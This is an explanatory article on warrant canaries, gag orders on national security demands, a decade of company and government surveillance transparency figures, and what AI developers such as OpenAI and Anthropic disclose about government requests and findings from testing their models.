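The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had supported Twitter in court with the American Civil Liberties Union, called the decision "a new low in judicial deference". EFF described it as part of a trend of "prior restraint lite", in which courts let the government stop people from speaking about its investigations in ways they would never accept elsewhere. It contrasted the ruling with the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let *The New York Times* publish despite the government's warnings of serious damage.

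The comparison is limited because the *Times* got its documents from a leaker and had no legal duty to the government to keep them secret, while Twitter's figures came from orders that carried such a duty. The Supreme Court's short 1971 opinion also set no general test for prior restraints, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out when it rejected a similar argument in the 2017 case. EFF's complaint that the court applied a much more deferential test is only partly right. The court used strict scrutiny, but it gave great weight to the FBI's predictions, and the episode of 2013 and 2014 is a reason to be cautious about such predictions.

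EFF later asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It warned that the government could now gag "virtually anyone who interacts with a government agency", including witnesses to crimes and victims of police misconduct, and stop them from talking to their families or the press. But the Ninth Circuit relied on *Butterworth*, which protects a person's right to describe what they saw or suffered. Officials would also need a law that imposed the silence, as FISA does, and would have to satisfy strict scrutiny if that law singled out a subject. The danger is greater for information that officials give a witness in confidence, such as a suspect's name, because the Ninth Circuit's phrase "information transmitted confidentially as part of a legitimate government process" could cover it.

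A better objection concerns reports of zero. Suppose Northmail has received one national security letter and no FISA orders. It knows it has no FISA orders because none arrived, not because an official told it, and before the letter came it was free to say so. Once the letter arrives, Northmail can no longer disclose this fact, even though it did not learn it from the letter. The grand jury comparison fits this case badly, because Northmail is closer to Smith, who had his information before the state called him. The judges did not discuss the difference. The government would reply that a zero is the most useful figure an adversary could have. The harm from disclosing it is a serious argument for secrecy, but it does not explain why a company in this position should have fewer procedural protections than a cinema.

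On January 8, 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal from X Corp., formerly Twitter (The Washington Times, 2024). The Court takes such a case only if at least four of its nine justices vote to hear it. In declining, it did not endorse the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, and other appeals courts remain free to disagree. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, including California and Washington, where all six companies had their headquarters when they went to court.

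## Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a statement, repeated at regular intervals, that a company has not received a particular kind of secret demand. If such a demand arrives, the company stops repeating the statement and leaves readers to work out why. Companies that used canaries tried to inform customers before any order arrived, whereas the companies that went to court wanted to publish figures about secret orders they had already received. The name refers to the canaries that coal miners carried underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it harmed the miners.

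### How a canary works

Suppose a company called Northmail has never received a national security letter or a FISA order, and says so in a dated statement in its transparency report every January and July. The statement breaks no gag order because Northmail is not under one. On March 3 the FBI sends Northmail a national security letter and forbids it to reveal the letter. The statement would now be false, so Northmail leaves it out of the July report. A customer who compares the two reports can infer that a letter or an order arrived between them, although Northmail has not mentioned one.

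According to Gilens (2014), in *Everything you should know about … warrant canaries*, the FBI began using the PATRIOT Act in 2002 to demand that American libraries secretly hand over records of what their patrons read and did online. Some librarians used paper warrant canaries, putting up signs that said the FBI had not visited and advised patrons to watch for the signs' removal. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* includes a photograph of one.

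The storage company rsync.net, which keeps backup copies of customers' files, was an early online user of warrant canaries. Just Security's legal commentary *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* (October 2014) dates the company's canary to 2010, but the blog post *secrecy and search and seizures* had already described it in 2008. The company still publishes a message every week. In its message of November 9, 2026, on the page *rsync.net Warrant Canary*, it reported no warrants, subpoenas, searches or seizures at any of its four locations.

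rsync.net's message also contains that day's Reuters headlines and the previous day's basketball scores, which show that the company did not write a year's worth of messages in advance. A cryptographic signature shows that the message came from someone who holds the company's private key. rsync.net admits that neither measure would reveal that someone had forced it to sign a false message.

### Whether the government can force a false statement

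Canaries rest on the legal theory that the government can forbid speech more easily than it can compel a lie. The First Amendment limits its power to do either. The Supreme Court has held, for example, that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation acknowledges in *What is a warrant canary?* that courts have sometimes upheld compelled statements, such as health warnings on cigarettes, but says they have tended to require that the statement at least be true. When Planned Parenthood challenged a rule requiring doctors to warn abortion patients about suicidal thoughts, it lost because it had not shown that the warning was untruthful, misleading or irrelevant.

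In 2011, federal appeals judge Robert Sack suggested that compelled speech might deserve stricter limits than compelled silence. He observed that Galileo's dispute with the Church would probably be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of making him deny it.

Two law students developed the legal argument for warrant canaries in 2014. Naomi Gilens of Harvard argued that the First Amendment protects canaries and that an order to publish a false one must survive at least strict scrutiny. She urged a company to publish a canary as a test case and defend it in court, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Warrant Canaries as Tools for Transparency*. Rebecca Wexler of Yale extended the argument in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, an essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum.

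The government had defended gags on national security letters by arguing that they only stop recipients from revealing what the government has told them. Wexler replied that a company with a canary was already speaking before the FBI approached it, so the gag interrupts the company's own speech. This resembles the position of the Florida reporter in *Butterworth v. Smith*, who could describe what he knew before he testified. But the argument applies better to the statement than to its removal, because the removal tells readers that an order has arrived, which the company knows only because the government sent one.

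Wexler also doubted that the government could show that forcing a company to lie was narrowly tailored, since it already let companies report national security demands in bands of 250. Northmail could replace "none" with "0–249". She anticipated the government's reply that the change itself would reveal that the company had received its first order. For a small company the reply is strong, because that may be all an adversary wants to know.

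When Wexler wrote, the courts had not settled whether the gags were constitutional. She reasoned that if they upheld the gags as valid prior restraints, they should accept compelled false canaries too. The Ninth Circuit upheld the gags in 2017, according to Justia's summary of *Under Seal v. Sessions*, so her reasoning now counts against canaries in the western states. She also thought judges might object more to forced lies than to forced silence, which the 2017 ruling did not address.

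Some technical experts have doubted that warrant canaries work. Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, said in 2014 that every lawyer his team had consulted thought a canary would not work. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that courts "generally aren't impressed by this sort of thing" and that he could imagine a secret warrant that forbade triggering the canary. Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* quotes both. The law on national security letters forbids a recipient to disclose "to any person" that the FBI has sought records. A company that omits its canary statement after receiving a letter does so to tell customers exactly that, and a judge could treat the omission as a disclosure without ordering the company to lie.

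The closest real event is the shutdown of Lavabit, a secure email service. Its founder, Ladar Levison, received secret orders for customer data in 2013, closed the service and posted a message saying that the law prevented him from explaining why. Journalists quickly guessed that he had received a secret order. According to Wexler, the court held him in contempt for delaying compliance with the orders. The case therefore does not show whether a judge would have punished him for the signal alone.

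No US court has directly ruled on whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a canary that is no longer true. Twitter's lawsuit did not settle the question, because Twitter wanted to report when it had received zero orders and the government had not told it to make a false statement. A test case might go badly for the company. Just Security pointed out that the government would probably fight only when it had strong reasons for secrecy, and that the company would not know them.

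EFF therefore advises a company that receives a secret order to ask a court for protection before dropping its canary, and to leave a few months between the period a statement covers and its publication. The delay gives the court time to rule but also makes the warning late. If Northmail published its January–June statement on December 31, it would have about ten months after the March 3 letter to get a ruling, but customers could go on using the service without a warning during that time. With a weekly canary, customers might notice within days, but Northmail would have almost no time to go to court.

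A legislature can avoid compelling companies to lie by banning warrant canaries in advance. Australia did this in 2015, when it required telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' communications. Agencies need a special warrant to search those records for a journalist's sources, and the law makes it a crime to disclose the existence or non-existence of such a warrant. A phone company that has never received one cannot legally say so, so it has no statement to remove later. A similar American law would face a First Amendment challenge because it would restrict companies that had received nothing from the government.

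### Apple's missing sentence

Apple published its first transparency report, *Report on Government Information Requests*, on November 5, 2013. In the notes after the tables, the company wrote, "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act." It added that it would expect to challenge such an order. EFF welcomed the statement as a canary and told readers that if the sentence disappeared from the next report, they could safely assume Apple had received an order.

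The sentence was missing from Apple's next two reports, which covered the second half of 2013 and the first half of 2014. The technology site GigaOm noticed the omission in September 2014. By then Apple had adopted a different sentence, which said it had received no orders "for bulk data".

One explanation is that Apple had received a Section 215 order. According to emptywheel, the government was getting about 200 such orders a year, most of them for records that some internet companies had refused to supply in response to national security letters. Apple held records, such as call histories, that the government could plausibly obtain this way. The new sentence is consistent with this explanation, because Apple could truthfully say it had received no orders for bulk data even if it had received one for a single customer's records.

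The other explanation is that the government's new reporting terms no longer allowed the old sentence. Those terms took effect on January 27, 2014, and the new sentence first appeared the same day in Apple's *Update on National Security and Law Enforcement Orders* (2014). Apple now reported 0–249 national security orders, and the government interpreted its terms as barring companies from reporting zero for one kind of order. MTLR's *Apple’s Canary Fails to Chirp*, a post on a law review's blog, gave both explanations without choosing between them. 9to5Mac's *Apple removes language from Transparency Reports signaling new government requests for data* also named the new terms as a possible cause. Wexler thought the disappearance was probably a false alarm caused by the change of format.

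The matching date makes the new terms the more likely cause, though it does not rule out an order. Apple could not settle the question either, because the gag would have barred it from disclosing an order and the government's reading of the terms barred it from denying one.

The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian concluded that a canary "needs to stay in the same place and use the same language", according to Techdirt's *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* (2014). Techdirt also raised the possibility that the Justice Department had pressed Apple to drop the old wording even though no order had arrived.

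### Pinterest, Reddit and Riseup

The image-sharing site Pinterest sent a clearer signal. From July 2013, its quarterly reports included the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 it switched to reporting 0–249 every half-year. A company that has received no secret demands has no reason to use the government's reporting ranges, so EFF thought the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received one.

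Reddit, a large discussion site, said in its report of early 2015 that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. Its next report, published on March 31, 2016, omitted the statement. When users asked why, chief executive Steve Huffman said he had been advised not to say anything either way. Schneier (2016) noted in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* that outsiders could not learn how many people the presumed order affected, whom it targeted or how long it would last.

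Riseup, a collective that provides email to political activists, is unusual because the public later learned why its canary lapsed. It had stated that it had received no national security letters or FISA orders and was under no FISA gag. In autumn 2016 it failed to renew the canary on time, and many users feared that the government was spying on activists. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with a gag order and had complied after running out of legal options. The warrants concerned the contact address of a group that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline, and an account used for ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

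Users were therefore right that a secret order had arrived but wrong about its purpose. Riseup later said that its canary had been so broad that a minor event could look like a major one, and it narrowed the wording. Narrower wording reduces such false alarms, but it also means that more kinds of demand would trigger no warning.

### Canary Watch and the false alarms

A canary is useful only if someone checks it. In 2015 EFF and several partners, including the Calyx Institute, a privacy nonprofit that hosted the site, launched Canary Watch to list canaries and track changes to them. It began with 11 canaries and had nearly 70 a year later. First Look Media, the publisher of The Intercept, also adopted a canary in 2015 and released software called AutoCanary (The Intercept, *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary*, 2015).

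The partners closed the project in 2016, soon after Reddit's change increased searches for the term about tenfold. EFF said the project had achieved its goals, but its account of the year mostly lists reasons canaries are hard to interpret. Companies renewed them days or weeks late, changed their grammar or moved them to new addresses. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged, and some disappeared along with the whole website. Because companies published them as web pages, PDFs, images and files on a code-sharing site, software could not easily monitor them all.

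When companies forget to renew their canaries, a lapse becomes weaker evidence of an order, even at an honest company. Suppose that in one year three canaries lapse because an order arrived and seven lapse because someone forgot. A reader who knows only that a canary lapsed should put the chance of an order at 3 in 10. If only one company had forgotten, the chance would be 3 in 4. In practice, the reader can't know these numbers, because the companies that received orders may not say so.

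When the warrant canary of SpiderOak, an encrypted storage company, disappeared in 2018, the company said the canary had only changed. In *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, Schneier replied that changing a canary is equivalent to removing it, and that SpiderOak had either received a secret order or misunderstood how canaries work. A company that had received an order might give the same harmless explanation, so customers had little reason to rely on it.

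Even a well-kept canary can give only one warning if it states that the company has never received a secret order. After Northmail removes that statement, customers cannot tell whether more orders arrive. Northmail could then start publishing a weekly statement that no order had arrived that week, but each missing statement would reveal roughly when an order came, which a court would be more likely to see as breaking the gag. Northmail could also publish a separate statement for each kind of demand, which would allow one warning for each.

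### Canaries in 2025 and 2026

Like rsync.net, the developers of Kicksecure, a security-focused operating system, maintain a signed canary. They warn on the discussion page *Warrant Canary Draft* that only the current signed version counts. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has kept six canary statements on its site since 2019, according to Technically Private. They list things Cloudflare says it has never done, such as handing over its encryption keys or installing law enforcement equipment on its network. Customers would learn more from the removal of one of these statements than from the removal of a general canary, because they would know which claim to doubt.

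Apple never restored its sentence about Section 215, but in May 2026 it still stated on its transparency page that it had received no orders for bulk data. Apple would have to drop that statement if it received a bulk order like Verizon's in 2013, but it could keep it no matter how many individual accounts the NSA selected under Section 702.

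## What a decade of transparency reports has revealed and changed

Apple still states that it has received no orders for bulk data, but the number of its customers' accounts under surveillance has grown. In the first half of 2025, Apple handed over data from 75,500 to 75,999 accounts in response to FISA demands for content, more than five times as many as in the first half of 2018. Customers could learn of this growth only from counts published over several years, not from a warrant canary. Several of the largest companies have now published such counts for more than a decade.

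### Company counts and the official count

Google has published figures going back to 2009. FISA content requests covered 14,000 to 14,499 Google accounts in the first half of 2013, when PRISM became public, and 118,000 to 118,499 in the second half of 2023. Over the same period, the number of requests fell from the 500–999 band to the 0–499 band, so a reader who followed only the requests would have thought that surveillance was shrinking. Requests can fall while the number of accounts rises because one directive can cover any number of accounts.

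Microsoft's *US National Security Orders Report* shows that the number of accounts affected by content orders fell from 19,000–19,999 in the first half of 2014 to 12,000–12,499 two years later. The number did not pass its earlier peak until late 2021.

Facebook reported that FISA content requests covered 5,000 to 5,999 users in the first half of 2013. Proton, which sells encrypted online services, calculated that Meta's FISA content figure grew by 2,486 percent between 2014 and 2024, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. If Meta started 2014 near its early 2013 level, it was reporting well over 100,000 accounts per half-year by 2024.

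The government estimated that Section 702 had 129,080 targets in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives estimates of 268,590 for 2023, 291,824 for 2024 and 349,823 for 2025. The table compares this growth with growth in the number of accounts under FISA content demands at three companies.

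| | Around 2017 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Section 702 targets | 129,080 (full year 2017) | 268,590 (full year) | 2.1 times |
| Google | 44,000–44,499 (second half of 2017) | 118,000–118,499 (second half) | 2.7 times |
| Microsoft | 12,500–12,999 (second half of 2017) | 24,000–24,999 (first half) | 1.9 times |
| Apple | 13,500–13,999 (first half of 2018) | 56,500–56,999 (second half) | 4.2 times |

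All four series rise, and some of the smaller movements match too. ODNI says its count has gone up every year except 2020, an exception it attributes partly to the pandemic. Google's and Microsoft's figures also slipped a little in the first half of 2020, though Apple's kept climbing. The agreement is useful evidence because the agencies count the people they target, while the companies count the accounts they receive demands for.

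Adding the companies' figures together is a mistake. The accounts that Google, Microsoft and Apple reported for the first half of 2023 add up to about 190,000, or some 70 percent of that year's official targets, but that does not mean the three companies served 70 percent of the targets. Suppose the shipping agent in Dubai has an account with each of them. The companies' reports would include the agent three times. ODNI counts the agent once if the agencies know that the three accounts belong to the same person, and three times if they don't. If surveillance lasts all year, adding the companies' reports for both half-years counts the agent six times. The official total also includes phone numbers and accounts at every other provider.

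The companies also count differently. Apple counts accounts for which it provided data, Microsoft counts accounts affected by orders that it received or that were still active, and Facebook has described its figure as the accounts specified in requests. The figures also combine Section 702 with traditional FISA orders, but Section 702 must account for nearly all of the large companies' totals. The FISA Court issued only 1,437 orders based on probable cause in 2017, when Google alone had more than 44,000 accounts under content demands.

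Some publications add up the figures despite these problems. The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports Proton's finding that Apple, Google and Meta shared information from 3.5 million accounts with the federal government over a decade, or 6.7 million with FISA requests included. An account under surveillance for five years could be counted ten times in the larger figure. OpenODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Reports 2013–2024*, an unofficial compilation, makes a similar error by adding up each year's targets and describing the total, 2,127,201, as the number of people targeted since 2013.

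### Mistakes in the reports

Companies have got their own numbers wrong, sometimes for years. In April 2017 Microsoft reported that it received 1,000 to 1,499 FISA content orders in the first half of 2016, up from 0–499 in the previous half-year. Fortune (2017) covered the jump. Microsoft then corrected the figure to 0–499, the same range as in the previous half-year, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Updates Foreign Surveillance Request Count*.

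*Sharing Our Latest Transparency Report* (Sonderby, 2019) disclosed a "significant undercounting" of Facebook accounts under FISA content requests, dating back to 2015. Facebook had also overstated the number of requests in one half-year, which it moved from the 500–999 band to 0–499. It had shown its figures to the government before publishing each report, but this had not revealed the mistakes. In January 2021, Google noted corrections to its FISA account figures for eight consecutive half-years, from late 2015 to early 2019.

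Outsiders had almost no chance of catching these errors, because only the company and the government know the true numbers. The official count is too broad to expose an error at one firm. In each case the public learned of the mistake because the company admitted it.

A change in how a company counts requests can look like a change in surveillance. For the second half of 2017, Apple reported more than 16,000 national security requests covering about 8,000 accounts. From 2018 it counted orders instead of individual requests, and for the first half of that year it reported fewer than 500 FISA content requests, covering at least 13,500 accounts. In *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, a study of telecommunications companies, the Canadian researcher Christopher Parsons made the lack of common standards a main criticism. American law sets the ranges in which companies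 report these numbers but lets each company decide what counts as an account.

### What happens after delivery

Companies cannot see what happens to data after they deliver it, so they cannot count how often agencies search the stored messages, share Americans' names with each other, or make mistakes. Official reports cover some of this. In 2025, for example, the NSA revealed 24,487 Americans' identities to other agencies that had asked for them, nearly twice as many as the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure.

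The official figures also have gaps, and the most serious known one concerns searches. Suppose an FBI agent searches the stored data for the shipping agent in Dubai. Because the shipping agent is a foreigner, the search does not need the approval that a search for an American requires. It returns thousands of messages, which the FBI agent can filter by correspondent. If the FBI agent selects the valve manufacturer in Ohio, the screen shows only the manufacturer's messages, much as a search for its name would have done, but without the approval that such a search needs.

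On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court approved another year of collection in an opinion that objected to filters of this kind. The opinion is secret, so the public knows about it from press reports. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Wired reported that the filters let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals, written justifications and records that the law has required since 2024. The New York Times reported that the court treated narrowing the results to one American's messages as a search for that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Times later reported that the Justice Department was appealing.

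The government had 180 days, until September 13, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, had asked for publication by May 15. In July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected to meet the legal deadline. On October 26 Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained that the opinion was still secret and demanded, by November 6, the names of the officials responsible. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion on November 24, and the government had not published it by December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

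The seriousness of the problem is disputed. Jake Laperruque argues in Just Security that the filters let agencies search for Americans without audits or review, and that officials left these searches out of the annual count (the article also appeared in Homeland Security Newswire as *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). If he is right, the official figure of 7,413 FBI searches for Americans in 2025 is too low, and the 98 or 99 percent compliance rates that officials quote cover only the searches that agents logged.

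The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law blog that favors renewal, gives a milder account based on a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Officials did not originally regard narrowing a set of results as a new search, but the Justice Department later concluded that it was, and the FBI's system now records and restricts it as one. Both accounts may be right, since a mistaken definition would also have kept these searches out of the count. The opinion could settle how much the agencies knew, but Congress is debating renewal without a public version of it.

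### Whether the reports changed anything

Many companies that were not on the NSA's slide now publish transparency reports. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors cooperate across borders, uses the reports of eight firms, including Airbnb, Snap and TikTok, to measure how much data European authorities request. It counted 303,289 requests in 2024, about 3.5 times as many as in 2018. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, reports "None" for national security requests in every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025. This is more useful to its customers than any band, because it rules out requests about even one account.

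There is much less evidence that the reports restored trust. The studies of Google searches and Wikipedia page views measured how people reacted to the leaks, not whether companies' figures reassured them. Forrester found in 2015 that most foreign firms that worried about American providers had responded by encrypting more of their data, which suggests a different remedy.

The reports have a poor record of restraining the government. The number of targets reported by the government and the number of affected accounts reported by companies have both risen almost every year since publication began. No one knows how fast they would have risen without the reports, but the growth makes it hard to argue that embarrassment over the numbers held the agencies back.

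The largest documented cut was in the FBI's searches for Americans, which companies cannot see. According to OpenODNI, these searches fell from 2.96 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, after the FISA Court criticized the bureau's compliance. They fell again after Congress wrote stricter approval rules into law in 2024. The figures count logged searches, so they may exclude the filters, but a change in logging is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. The Oversight Board's staff worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches.

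In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new certification for drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved the certification in April, after the government had amended the rules. The judges could demand this change because they could read the confidential rules, which readers of transparency reports cannot see.

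Company figures have played a small part in litigation over Section 702. The Justice Department cited Facebook's first total in 2013 to show how few accounts were involved, and European judges learned about PRISM mainly from official documents. The *Hasbajrami* ruling that searches for Americans require a warrant came from the criminal case of Agron Hasbajrami, who had pleaded guilty to attempting to support a terrorist group. The government told him only after he had begun his sentence that some of its evidence came from Section 702, according to Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*. Defendants need such notice to bring a challenge. In 2025, the government announced in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information.

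Members of Congress use the numbers mostly as supporting material. When Bloomberg reported Proton's findings in April 2026, Wyden said the information would "inevitably be abused" without new safeguards. But that year's renewal fight was mostly about warrants for searches, a subject on which company reports contain no data.

The reports have been more revealing about gag orders. In the second half of 2018, 58 percent of American requests to Facebook came with an order not to tell the user. By the first half of 2025, the share was 77.3 percent of 81,064 requests, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Without Meta's figures, the public would not know that secrecy became more common at one of the largest companies after the Justice Department set limits on secrecy requests in 2017. Meta's total also includes requests from state and local police, so the rise does not prove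 that federal prosecutors ignored those limits.

Some gags on national security letters have also ended. The 2015 law requires the FBI to review old gags, and Google publishes each letter it becomes free to release, removing details to protect users' privacy. In August 2024 it released one letter from April 2011 and another from January 2024. Google's band for letters in the second half of 2020 is now 15–499 instead of 0–499, presumably because it has published 15 of them. This is one of the few ways a reported band has become more exact over time.

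### Encryption as the alternative

On October 30, 2013, The Washington Post, citing Snowden's documents, reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data as it moved over private links abroad between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Google was already working to encrypt such links. Yahoo promised in November to encrypt its own by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft announced similar plans in December.

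Transparency reports cover the legal demands that companies receive, so they could not have included this collection, which involved no demand. It took place overseas, outside Section 702. The main rules for such spying come from Executive Order 12333, a presidential directive that, as Microsoft points out, does not authorize agencies to compel a company to hand over data. When an agency secretly taps a cable, encryption makes the copied data unreadable without the keys, whether or not the company ever learns of the tap.

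Encrypted links do not protect against a directive, because the company holds the keys and must deliver readable messages. Microsoft says it gives no government its encryption keys, but it supplies data from specific accounts when a valid order requires it. The number of Google accounts subject to FISA content requests increased more than sevenfold in the ten years after the Post's story. Part of that rise may come from agencies that lost access to the links and turned to legal demands instead, although the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

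End-to-end encryption limits what a company can deliver. Signal, a messaging service, received a grand jury subpoena in a criminal case in October 2026 and could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union told Bloomberg that such protections matter "because the legal protections aren't there".

End-to-end encryption has drawbacks and limits. Users who lose their password or device may lose their data, because the provider cannot restore it. Apple offers it for most cloud data but leaves it off by default, and Meta announced in 2026 that it would remove the option from Instagram's chats because few people used it. Connection records also remain available, and the number of Apple accounts under FISA demands for such non-content data rose from 7,500–7,999 in the first half of 2018 to 62,500–62,999 in the first half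 of 2025, faster than the number under content demands.

Transparency reports reveal little about the effect of encryption. If Apple hands over a target's email, that target counts as one account whether or not they encrypt their photos and backups end to end. The government might get much less from a target who does, but the published figure would be the same.

Defenders of transparency reports can fairly answer that reporting and encryption serve different purposes. Encryption protects the people who use it but doesn't show the public how far surveillance extends. Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, argued in 2014 that the figures were meant to inform public debate, and they have done so at least in part. Anyone can use them to check that Section 702 reaches a small fraction of accounts and that the fraction has grown severalfold.

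Defenders of transparency reports can also argue that the companies helped bring about the official figures. The Director of National Intelligence promised yearly totals while the companies were suing to publish theirs, and Congress made official reporting compulsory in 2015. Snowden's leaks had put pressure on the government too, so how much the companies contributed is uncertain. The companies' reports also give the public a source besides the agencies' own counts, and a sudden divergence between the two would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

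## What AI developers publish about their dealings with security agencies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, store their users' conversations, so police and intelligence agencies can demand them much as they demand email. Both companies publish transparency reports like those of Google and Microsoft, but such reports leave out their other dealings with security agencies. The companies also tell officials what they find when they test unreleased models, let the government examine models before launch, and supply models for classified work.

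### Demands for user data

The two companies sort government demands into the usual categories of non-content, content and emergency requests. For a chatbot, content means the user's prompts and uploads and the model's responses. The table shows the requests each company received in selected half-years.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first half of 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
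| OpenAI, second half of 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, second half of 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, second half of 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, second half of 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI grew about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. The newest totals come from *Trust & transparency*, a page on OpenAI's website. The reports do not include the number of ChatGPT users in each period, so the growth could come from more users, police learning to make such requests, or both.

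In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. The law lets a company refuse an emergency request, so the emergency figure probably reflects OpenAI's own decisions more than the other two do.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic provided data in response to both content requests it received and seven of its 20 non-content requests. It also reported seven preservation requests, in which an agency asks the company to keep a copy of data while the agency obtains a legal order. OpenAI's figure of 307 accounts for non-content requests is not comparable with Anthropic's 55, because OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic counts all the accounts that the requests covered, whether or not it provided data.

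Anthropic's numbers may be low partly because it urges agencies to send requests directly to the customer where possible. Microsoft asks the same for its business customers and publishes the outcomes. In the second half of 2025, it received 190 requests worldwide for business customers' accounts, 96 of which ended without any disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic do not separate business accounts from personal ones. Google, Microsoft and Meta also run chatbots, but their national security figures are totals for many services, so readers cannot tell whether any of those demands covered chatbot conversations.

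When Anthropic updated its transparency page on July 23, 2026, it added figures on banned accounts and child safety for the first half of the year, but its newest report on government requests still covered the second half of 2025.

### The national security bands

Neither company includes secret demands in the totals above. Each reports them separately, using one of the four formats in the law. OpenAI reported 0–249 national security demands, covering 0–249 accounts, for July to December 2025. Anthropic reported 0–99 demands and 0–99 accounts for 2023, and the same ranges for 2024.

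Anthropic's format has narrower bands than OpenAI's, but it allows only one report a year, on figures that are at least a year old. OpenAI can publish as soon as a half-year ends. If OpenAI reports its lowest band for both halves of a year, it could have received up to 498 demands, about five times the maximum in Anthropic's band.

Suppose an AI developer receives its first Section 702 directive in late January 2026, and the government then sends it 150 selectors. In OpenAI's format, the company could publish 0–249 in July 2026, the same range it would publish if it had received nothing. In Anthropic's format, it would have to wait until at least the end of December 2027, but it would then publish 100–199 accounts, which would tell customers that the government was collecting from at least 100 of them.

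The newest national security figure in Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 is for 2024, when police hardly ever approached the company. A year's delay matters more for a young company than for an established one because the number of requests it receives can rise quickly, as OpenAI's total for ordinary requests shows.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish one total for all national security demands, whereas Google, Apple and Microsoft report FISA demands for content separately. Users therefore cannot tell whether the total includes directives for the text of conversations or only national security letters for names and addresses. In exchange, the combined formats have no 540-day wait before a company can report the first order for a new product, which would otherwise affect companies that launch products as often as AI developers do.

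EFF took Pinterest's switch from reporting zero to reporting a band as a sign that secret demands had arrived. The bands that OpenAI was already using for the first half of 2024, and Anthropic for 2023, are weaker evidence of such demands. A company that expects a secret demand sooner or later has a reason to start with a band, because customers will then see no change when the first demand arrives.

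### Promises to report findings

A transparency report counts what officials ask for but not what a company volunteers, which can be much more. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. OpenAI publishes its count of these reports, but no company publishes a similar count of what it learns by testing its own models, such as that a model has a dangerous ability.

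In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what eight developers had promised to tell governments. Anthropic had committed to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level requires. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous threshold and poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

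Anthropic and Google promised to inform the government, but not to tell the public when they had done so. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code doesn't require them to tell the public that they have made these reports.

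OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular reports on how criminals and foreign governments misuse their models. OpenAI issued eight between February 2024 and October 2025. The reports describe what users did with released products, so they would not cover something a company's own researchers found while testing an unreleased model.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The first major finding of this kind to become public concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data unreadable without the key. Two older families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves, protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued newer standards, called post-quantum cryptography, that should also withstand future quantum computers.

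VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by the news site Axios, that talks with the government started in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. They spoke to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and the talks stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

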